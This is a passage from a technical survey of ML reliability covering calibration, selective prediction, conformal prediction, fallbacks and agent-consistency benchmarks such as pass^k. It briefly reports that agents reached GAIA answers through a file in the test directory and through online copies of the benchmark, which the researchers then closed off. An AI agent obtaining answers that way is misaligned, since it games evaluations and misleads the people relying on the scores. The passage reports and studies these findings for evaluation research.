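Confidence scores were more reliable in one large test with corrupted photographs, in which Mucsányi and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions at increasing severity. Accuracy fell from about 78% to less than 25%, but the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers stayed almost constant for nearly every method. On CIFAR-10's smaller pictures, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. Calibration error also changed little under mild corruption on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it grew considerably for some methods, much as it did for the ageing gas sensors.

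Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety may explain the difference. The two experiments also used different networks, so the dataset may not be the only cause. Either way, a good result on one dataset is weak evidence about results on another.

The failure rate among confident answers can rise even when AUROC stays the same. Suppose 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones have confidence above some threshold, both before and after the images deteriorate. When the model is right on 800 of 1,000 images, 640 right and 60 wrong answers exceed the threshold, so about 9% of the confident answers are wrong. When it is right on only 250, 200 right and 225 wrong answers exceed the threshold, so 53% of the confident answers are wrong. The scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but many more of the answers are wrong. A threshold chosen on clean images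 is therefore unsafe on corrupted ones.

### How training changes a language model's confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which rewards it for assigning accurate probabilities. At this stage its probabilities are generally well calibrated, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and this post-training tends to make it overconfident. One reason is that the reward models used to score answers during this training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

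Rewards for correctness have a similar effect. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns, on average, a tenth of a point more than "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score answers this way. In experiments on three small models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. Heavier penalties for overconfident mistakes reduced it.

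The type of post-training matters too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate but barely changed their AUROC, which went from 0.806 to 0.809. Their calibration error fell slightly, to 13.5 points, mainly because their accuracy rose towards their existing confidence. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of 3.4 points, even in models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Overconfidence therefore seems to result from what developers reward, and later training can largely undo it. *CALIBER* (2026) addresses overconfidence during reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for correct answers and for accurate confidence before and after the model reasons.

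### How often models are confidently wrong

The quality of stated confidence varies greatly between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of four options at random and stating 25% confidence. The benchmark treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also improves when a model knows more answers, so part of the range reflects differences in knowledge.

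*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined the wrong answers that models from six companies gave in the "buried" condition of a question-answering test. Of the 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, 120 (72%) had a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of 100, and 15 had less than 50. After a provisional review of the scoring, there were fewer wrong answers, and the share with a confidence of about 80 or more fell to about 50%. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more, while Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

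The 72% is the share of mistakes that were made confidently, so most confident answers could still have been right. If a model answers 1,000 questions, 950 of them confidently, and 30 of its 40 mistakes are among those 950, then 75% of its mistakes are confident but only about 3% of its confident answers are mistakes. The first percentage is the share of failures that a confidence threshold would miss, and the second indicates how far a user can trust a confident answer.

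A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8 out of 100, and 67.9% of all its answers were both wrong and stated with a confidence of at least 80. Its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than chance, so accepting only answers above a higher confidence threshold would not have helped users avoid the wrong ones.

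## Withholding uncertain predictions and setting error limits

Engineers can use selective prediction when a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance. They set a confidence threshold, act only on the outputs that reach it, and send the remaining inputs to a fallback, such as a person or a slower program.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If $g(x)$ equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains, then

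$$\text{coverage}=\sum_x g(x)\,p(x),\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_x F(x)\,g(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_x g(x)\,p(x)}.$$

The table shows an invented test of 1,000 labelled images.

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 60 | 90% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 21 | 70% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
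| 0.90 | 500 | 8 | 50% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 30% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A perfect ranking would put all 100 wrong answers at the bottom, so selective risk at 90% coverage would be zero instead of 6.7%.

The oldest rule for choosing a threshold, which Chow published in 1957, compares the penalty for a mistake with the penalty for abstaining. Suppose these penalties are 1 and $c$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected penalty of $1-p$, which is lower than the penalty for abstaining when $p$ is above $1-c$. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. The rule requires calibrated probabilities and known penalties. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out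 that it would be hard to set a penalty for disengaging a car's autopilot. It instead sets a limit on selective risk and looks for the highest coverage within that limit.

### Why a tuned threshold misses its target

Suppose the limit is 3%, which a threshold of 0.80 just meets in the invented test. If testers always pick the lowest threshold whose measured risk is within the limit, the true risk will exceed the limit about half the time or more. The measured risk is as likely to be too low as too high, and searching over many thresholds favours those whose measured risk is too low by chance.

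Testers can correct for this by comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound, calculated from the binomial distribution. The last column of the table gives these bounds. Each has a 1% chance of being too low, so all five hold together with at least 95% confidence. None is below 3%, so this test cannot support the limit at any threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 barely lowers the bound, because the risk is then estimated from fewer answers. With 10,000 images and the same error rates, the bound at 0.90 would be 2.1%. The testers could then guarantee the 3% limit, but the model would answer only half the inputs instead of 70%.

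Geifman and El-Yaniv automated this method. Their program tries about $\log_2 m$ thresholds on $m$ labelled cases, halving the range each time, and divides the permitted chance of a false guarantee equally among the thresholds. They tested it on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, and permitted a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. The table shows three of their six targets. The recalculated bound is not in their paper and comes from applying their formula to their counts.

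| Target | Coverage in the check | Risk when setting the threshold | Reported bound | Recalculated bound | Risk in the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.79% | 0.99% | 1.5% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.60% | 1.99% | 2.5% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.54% | 4.91% | 5.8% | 4.86% |

The risk in the check stayed below the reported bound for all six targets, but these bounds are too low for 99.9% confidence. For the 1% target, the model made 31 mistakes in about 3,911 answers. A model with a true risk of 0.99% would make that few mistakes about 12% of the time, but 99.9% confidence allows only 0.1%. The method is broadly sound, but a user who needs 99.9% confidence would have to accept a higher error limit or lower coverage than the paper reports.

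A second, smaller weakness of the search is that its correction counts only the thresholds the program tried. Each result determines which threshold the program tries next, so different results could have led it to many others. *SIFT* (2026) instead uses a finite list of $K$ candidate thresholds and gives each one $1/K$ of the permitted risk, which avoids the problem if testers fix the list in advance.

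### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of withholding one. It guarantees how often the set contains the right answer, whatever the model. The split version, which keeps calibration data separate from training data, works as follows for a classifier and a 90% target:

1. Run the trained model on $n$ labelled cases that it was not trained on, say 1,000.
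2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $k=\lceil (n+1)\times 0.9\rceil$, which is the 901st smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most 0.80, meaning every label with a probability of at least 20%.

If the detector gives the grey shape by the kerb a probability of 60% for "pedestrian", 25% for "bin" and 15% for "cyclist", the set contains "pedestrian" and "bin".

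The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one operational profile satisfy this. Write $S_1,\dots,S_n$ for the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ for the score of the new input's right answer, and assume no ties. By exchangeability, $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. The set contains the right answer exactly when that rank is at most $k$, so

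$$P(\text{set contains the right answer})=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 0.9.$$

The correction in step 3 matters most for small samples. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the corrected position is the tenth smallest score, which gives 91% coverage. Without the correction, it would be the ninth, which gives only 9/11, or 82%. With fewer than nine cases, the corrected position doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label.

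The proof guarantees that even a useless model meets the target, but such a model's sets contain too many labels to be of much help. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) states that conformal prediction ensures validity but not informativeness.

### What the 90% covers

Researchers use "coverage" for both the share of inputs a selective model answers and the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer. "Set coverage" is a clearer name for the second.

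The 90% is an average over both new inputs and possible calibration samples, but a hospital calibrates its model once and keeps the resulting threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of set coverage across calibration samples. Its variance is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate and $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so about 95% of calibration samples give a set coverage between 88% and 92%. With 100 cases, the standard deviation is 3 points.

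A hospital that wants 95% confidence that its set coverage is at least 90% can use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. Its sets will then be somewhat larger, and set coverage will average 91.5%. Checking coverage on a few later cases adds more random variation. In a batch of 100, the observed set coverage could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96% even if nothing is wrong.

Average coverage can also hide poor results in one condition. If a tenth of the images are taken at night, prediction sets that contain the correct answer for 60% of night images and 93.3% of day images still have 90% coverage overall. Engineers can calibrate each condition separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) lists as a remedy for biased performance. The night sets then have to grow until 90% of them contain the correct answer. If only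 100 of the 1,000 calibration cases are night images, night coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The method also helps only with conditions that engineers thought to separate.

A system can treat an oversized prediction set as an abstention, as Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction. But the 90% coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the sets that remain. Suppose 400 of 1,000 images get a single label and 600 get two, and the 100 sets that miss the right answer are all single labels. The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, but a system that acts only on single labels is wrong 25% of the time. The system needs a bound on selective risk, the error rate among the answers it uses.

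### When the data change

When conditions change, the new data are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If the share of night images rises from 10% to 40% and nothing else changes, the coverage of the prediction sets in the example falls from 90% to 80%. Each available remedy has drawbacks.

Engineers who know the new mix can reweight the calibration scores, as they would reweight test results to estimate a failure rate. This restores the 90%, but the 1,000 weighted cases then provide only about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones.

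When cases depend on one another, as frames in a video clip do, they should not be calibrated as separate cases. If the clips themselves are independent, engineers can give each clip one score, that of its worst frame. The guarantee then applies to whole clips of the same kind. The calibration sample is much smaller, and the prediction sets are larger because they have to contain the right answer in every frame.

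For data that keep changing, a program can adjust the permitted miss rate after every prediction. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the right answer and 0 if it did not. The program updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.1-m_t),$$

so each miss makes the next sets larger and each success makes them slightly smaller. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows that the average miss rate differs from 10% by exactly $|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|/(\gamma T)$. The value of $\alpha_t$ cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the set includes every label once it reaches 0 and no labels once it reaches 1. With $\gamma=0.01$ and a starting value of 0.1, the difference is under one percentage point after 10,000 steps, however the data change.

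This method needs the right answer soon after each prediction, so it doesn't suit a hospital that waits months for a diagnosis. It also guarantees only the long-run average error rate, so errors could cluster, for example at night. Where no correction is possible, engineers can follow *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026). After a drift, that paper reports set coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, as a measurement rather than a guarantee.

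### From prediction sets to a bound on reliability

Safety engineers often want a lower bound on a network's reliability, the subject of Scheerer, Take and Klamroth's *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Conformal prediction is one way to get such a bound when the score measures the size of an error. In an example from *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a network predicts where a robot will be ten time steps later. With 1,000 calibration runs and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the limit is the 951st smallest score, and the next prediction's score has at least a 95% probability of staying within it. Engineers can compare this limit with the error the robot's controller can tolerate.

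The guarantee is easier to misread when each run either passes or fails. Suppose engineers test 59 runs and predict "safe" for new runs if all 59 pass, and "safe or unsafe" if any fail. Conformal theory guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the prediction will be correct for at least 95% of new runs. The guarantee holds even for a system that fails on a fifth of its runs, because the engineers will almost certainly see a failure and predict "safe or unsafe", which cannot be wrong.

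Coppola and Mazo (2025) make this objection in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, using an example with two calibration cases. They conclude that such guarantees do not estimate a failure probability, and recommend ordinary binomial intervals for certifying safety. They also criticise an earlier application for choosing its error levels after seeing the data, which the theory does not allow.

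The advice is sound, although the theoretical conclusion seems slightly too strong. If engineers fix the levels beforehand and claim a failure rate below 5% only when the prediction is "safe", they will make a false claim at most 5% of the time. But this procedure is the same as the zero-failure test, which gives the same bound after 59 passes, so conformal prediction adds nothing when the score is pass or fail.

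### Fallbacks in computer systems

In *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (MLSys 2026), Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues added uncertainty thresholds and fallbacks to learned models in three tasks.

| Task | Uncertainty signal | Fallback | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how much memory bandwidth a server will use | Spread of a Bayesian network's predictions | Simulator or human designer | High spread on the server type where predictions failed |
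| Allocate processors to web services | Width of a conformal interval | Simple rule based on processor use | 2–11% fewer breaches of service targets |
| Direct requests to one of two storage drives | Distance from the centre of the training data | Send the request to both drives | Slowest requests 56% faster |

In the first task, six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on four familiar types of Google server, and 56% to 94% on Amber, a type they had not been trained on. The Bayesian network also failed on Amber, with an error of 48%, but the spread of its predictions rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second. When the team trained it on only two server types, its error was about 12% on two unfamiliar types and 56% on Amber. The spread was at most 3.4 gigabytes per second on the first two and 15.0 on Amber. The spread therefore distinguished the unfamiliar type on which the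 network failed from the two on which its error was much lower, but three unfamiliar types are too few to show how reliable it is.

The processor allocator was trained on loads of up to about 150 users. Beyond that, breaches of service targets rose, reaching more than 22% at 450 users. The conformal interval still helped, but its guarantee doesn't cover such loads, so its warnings had no known error rate. A Bayesian network reduced breaches by 4–16%, but using it meant replacing the existing model. A more cautious scaling rule had the fewest breaches but used up to three times as many processors.

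Speed determined the choice of method for the third task. A typical storage request takes about 100 microseconds. Calculating the distance took 7 microseconds, the Bayesian network took 238, and conformal prediction with 1,000 calibration cases took about 500. Conformal prediction was faster with 100 cases but flagged 99.84% of requests as uncertain. The simplest distance measure flagged about 5% of requests. A more elaborate one flagged 17% and sped up the slowest requests by only one more percentage point, though it sped up the average request by a larger margin.

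Gohil and colleagues recommend running a fallback alongside the model if the fallback uses few resources, so that its answer is ready when needed. If it uses many, they recommend starting it only after the model gives an uncertain prediction.

A fallback makes mistakes too. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe a payment company that switches to simpler fraud models when data or servers are unavailable. On a standard measure of detection quality, the weakest of the ordinary fallback models scored about 9% below the main model, and a last-resort model built into the application scored 58% below it. Outages trigger these fallbacks, not uncertainty, but the same arithmetic applies to both. With coverage $c$, selective risk $r$ and a fallback error rate $r_f$, the combined error rate is

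$$c\,r+(1-c)\,r_f.$$

Suppose a person checks the withheld images in the invented test and gets 10% of them wrong. The combined error rate is 7.0% at a threshold of 0.60, 5.1% at 0.80, 5.8% at 0.90 and 7.3% at 0.95. Raising the threshold above 0.80 lowers the model's error rate on the images it still classifies, but it raises the combined rate because the person takes over images that the model would have classified more accurately. The best threshold therefore depends on the accuracy of the fallback as well as the model.

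### Better rankings and dishonest abstention

Rabanser's thesis examines where uncertainty signals come from and why selective models fall short of a perfect ranking. Developers often save intermediate versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Rabanser found that the final model is more likely to be wrong on inputs where these checkpoints disagree. Using this disagreement doesn't require training several separate models, and Rabanser reports selective accuracy comparable to that of the best methods.

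The signal also worked well under differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that the model reveals little about any individual in the data. Many other uncertainty methods became less reliable with that noise. Training several models on the same sensitive data can also weaken the privacy guarantee.

Rabanser splits the gap between a model's risk–coverage curve and the perfect one into five parts:

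- noise in the task itself
- the model's limited ability to fit the task
- errors in ranking
- chance variation in a finite sample
- a remainder that includes poor training and changed conditions

This is useful because each part has a different remedy. For example, a larger model may fit the task better, and more validation data reduce chance variation. Correcting errors in ranking requires a method that reorders the answers, which recalibration usually does not do.

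The thesis also shows that a dishonest operator can abuse abstention. A lender could train its model to report artificially low confidence for applicants from one district, then decline to give them a decision, while the model's accuracy elsewhere stays high. The proposed defence is to audit calibration and use a cryptographic proof that the reported confidence came from the audited model. The audit could reveal, for example, that the model states 60% confidence for applicants from that district when it is right 95% of the time, but only if the test cases include enough of those applicants.

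### When abstaining is itself a failure

Withholding an uncertain prediction is safe only if what happens instead is safe. Gohil and colleagues' processor allocator could not abstain, because services would then run short of processors as load grew. For driving, Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a network that alerts the human driver, who they hope is awake, when its prediction is uncertain. But at 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 140 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over. If nobody can take over in time, the system needs an automatic response, such as slowing down, and engineers have to test that response as well.

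The people who handle the cases a model withholds have limited time. Suppose a hospital's model reads 1,000 scans a day and passes 100 to doctors, who have time for 120. A new scanner makes the model less confident, and coverage falls from 90% to 70%. The doctors then receive 300 scans a day, and after five days 900 are waiting. The model's selective risk may not have changed. Chow's rule also fails here, because its fixed penalty for abstaining does not rise as the queue grows.

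The withheld cases may also be the ones that matter most. Suppose 20 of those 1,000 scans show a tumour. The model withholds 100 scans, 15 of them with tumours, and makes only two mistakes on the rest, both missed tumours. Its selective risk is 0.2%, but it has found just three of the 20 tumours. If a doctor reads the withheld scans that afternoon, the model has helped by putting most of the tumours in a small group for review. If those scans go unread for weeks, most of the patients with tumours get their results later than everyone else.

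A requirement for a selective model therefore has to limit abstentions as well as errors. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a statistical upper bound on the risk among accepted cases and a lower bound on coverage, the share of cases accepted. A minimum for overall coverage is still too weak for a pedestrian detector. If a tenth of its images come from night driving, it could abstain on all of them and still reach 90% coverage, so it needs a separate minimum for night images.

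## Repeated runs and multi-step tasks: language models and agents

A language model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on the next run, because most models choose each word partly at random from a set of likely ones. Developers can suppress this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but small differences in rounding and server load can still change the output. In an agent, one changed word can lead to a different search, and every later step may then differ too.

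When a model's results vary between runs, each task has a probability of success $p_t$ instead of a fixed result. Running each task once estimates the average of these probabilities, but it cannot show whether the model fails on a few tasks every time or on every task occasionally.

### Two agents that average 80%

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others, while agent B solves each task 80% of the time. Their accuracy is the same, but their results over five runs of a randomly chosen task differ greatly.

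| Chance of success | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| In one run | 80% | 80% |
| In at least one of five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| In all five runs | 80% | 33% |

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ runs succeed pass^k. For one task with independent runs,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p_t)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k = p_t^{\,k},$$

and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. Testers who ran a task $n$ times and saw $c$ successes can estimate pass^k as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible sets of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With five successes in six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, which is too high on average.

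The right measure depends on what happens to a wrong answer. A programmer with good automatic tests can run agent B five times and keep whichever program passes, so pass@k matters. An airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day has no such check, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. Pan and colleagues recommend all-of-k reporting for this reason. Agent A also suits the airline because staff can learn which requests it cannot handle and take those over.

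### Separating tasks from runs

The variance of a single pass-or-fail result has two parts. If $\bar p$ is the average success probability, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_t)}_{\text{between tasks}}+\underbrace{\overline{p_t(1-p_t)}}_{\text{between runs}}.$$

Both agents have a total of 0.16. For agent A it all lies between tasks, and for agent B it all lies between runs.

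Two runs per task are enough to estimate how much of the variance in success is between tasks and how much is between runs of the same task. Let $p_t$ be the probability of success on task $t$, and $\bar p$ its average over tasks. The share of tasks on which both runs succeed estimates the average of $p_t^2$, and subtracting $\bar p^2$ leaves the variance between tasks. If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs overall and succeeds twice on 70% of tasks, the variance between tasks is $0.70-0.64=0.06$. The total variance is $0.80\times0.20=0.16$, so the variance between runs is 0.10.

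Testers can also use the split to calculate how much they gain from repeating runs. With $T$ independent tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is the between-task variance divided by $T$, plus the between-run variance divided by $TK$. For the agent in the example, a test of 26 tasks has a standard error of 7.8 percentage points with one run per task and 5.5 with five. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be 4.8 points, because the test would still contain only 26 tasks.

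### Twelve metrics for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

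The agents attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model then checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

The table shows the range of scores for the 15 agents on the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

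| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across five runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action types | Mix of actions across runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Sequence of actions across runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and the like | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
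| | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus expected calibration error | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier | 1 minus Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

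The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of progress, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

An engineer can learn more from the separate metrics than from the overall score. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and the most accurate agent on the leaderboard has an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for identifying which tasks it failed. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the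 most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### Testing the metrics

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$, where $\hat p_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$. A task contributes 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly between success and failure. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score. If it also reports zero confidence every time, its Brier metric is perfect too.

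Real agents show a milder version of this. Accuracy and outcome consistency together determine how often two runs of the same task both succeeded. The last two columns below are not on the leaderboard but are calculated from its figures, with five runs per task.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Both of two runs succeed | Success repeated in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 10% | 63% |
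| 50.3% | 0.55 | 36% | 72% |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 44% | 84% |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 75% | 95% |

The least accurate agent scores higher on outcome consistency than either of the agents near 50% accuracy, but much of that consistency comes from repeatedly failing the same tasks. It is also the least likely to repeat a success. Rabanser and colleagues want a measure that does not depend on accuracy, and a fixed set of failures is easier to manage than a random one. But a customer who got a correct refund yesterday cares about whether the agent will succeed again, which is shown in the last column.

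The "small improvements" are in an overall score that has little room to rise, because weak agents start with high scores for failing consistently and robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99. The chance of repeating a success differs much more between weak and strong agents, although part of that difference reflects accuracy.

Weighting the score's three dimensions equally is another choice that changes results. An agent with 49.9% accuracy scores 0.77, just above the 0.76 of an agent with 27.6% accuracy. If consistency counted for half of the score and the other two dimensions for a quarter each, the less accurate agent would lead by 0.76 to about 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues present equal weighting as a default and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their application. A brainstorming tool, for example, should not produce the same ideas every time.

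The fault test injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test program then retries the call itself up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of calls. Eight of the 15 agents have a fault score of 1.00, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle a tool that was down for an hour.

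The robustness metrics measure the fraction of its accuracy that an agent retains when conditions change, so a weak agent can still score well. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a robustness score of 0.98 on τ-bench, although the model solved only 20.5% of the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their safety score can hide one too, because it multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that does something catastrophic on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation on 4%.

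### Results for newer models

The preprint covered models released up to January 2026. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton, all four were much more accurate than earlier models, but reliability again improved only slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The team also corrected two mistakes in the preprint. The old formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose runs disagreed, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. The new formula gives four successes in five a score of 0.36. The team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in the test directory and through copies of the benchmark online, and closed both routes.

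*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models. It scores single answers to elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, rather than agents' work. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The team ran every prompt six times on 18 models and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly in four runs each, 16 answers in total.

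| Model | One run | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

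The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single run and averaged 85.8% on whole families. Consistency on this kind of question is improving. The family score rose by 24 points from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 and by 9 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, almost always gets the same result when it is run again on the same prompt. Each of its answers has a 97.8% chance of being right. If all 16 answers in a family were independent, it would get the whole family right only 70% of the time. If it always got the same result on the same prompt and only the four prompts were independent, the figure would be 91.5%, close to the measured 92.4%. Its remaining failures are mostly on prompts that it gets wrong every time, so asking again would not help. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to such prompts and half to variation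 between runs.

Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its variants. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the prompt families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt. Different models often failed the same one. In one family of spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts had 11 wrong answers in total.

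About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and by 3 points on vision tasks.

Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it in four tries, so the benchmark concentrates on known weak spots and its scores are not failure rates for simple questions in general. People also make mistakes on these "easy for humans" prompts. Four people answered each original prompt, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 (63%), even though the team had already removed prompts that fewer than three of the four solved. Because four different people answered, this result doesn't show how often one person would be right on all four tries.

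### Failures that survive rewording

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that rewording the question does little to fix. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 is 13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

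The team built a program that searches for such failures by combining prompt features, such as "restricts the answer to yes or no", and favouring the combinations that produced the worst responses. The team then took the top 45 prompts from each of nine experiments, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 responses to every rewording, for a total of 90,000 responses per experiment. Average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly.

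These rates don't measure how often users meet the problem, because the program selected the prompts for having failed. However, the failures were not limited to a single phrasing or run. Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to trace many failures to accidental patterns in those data, such as a style of question that appears mostly alongside one kind of response.

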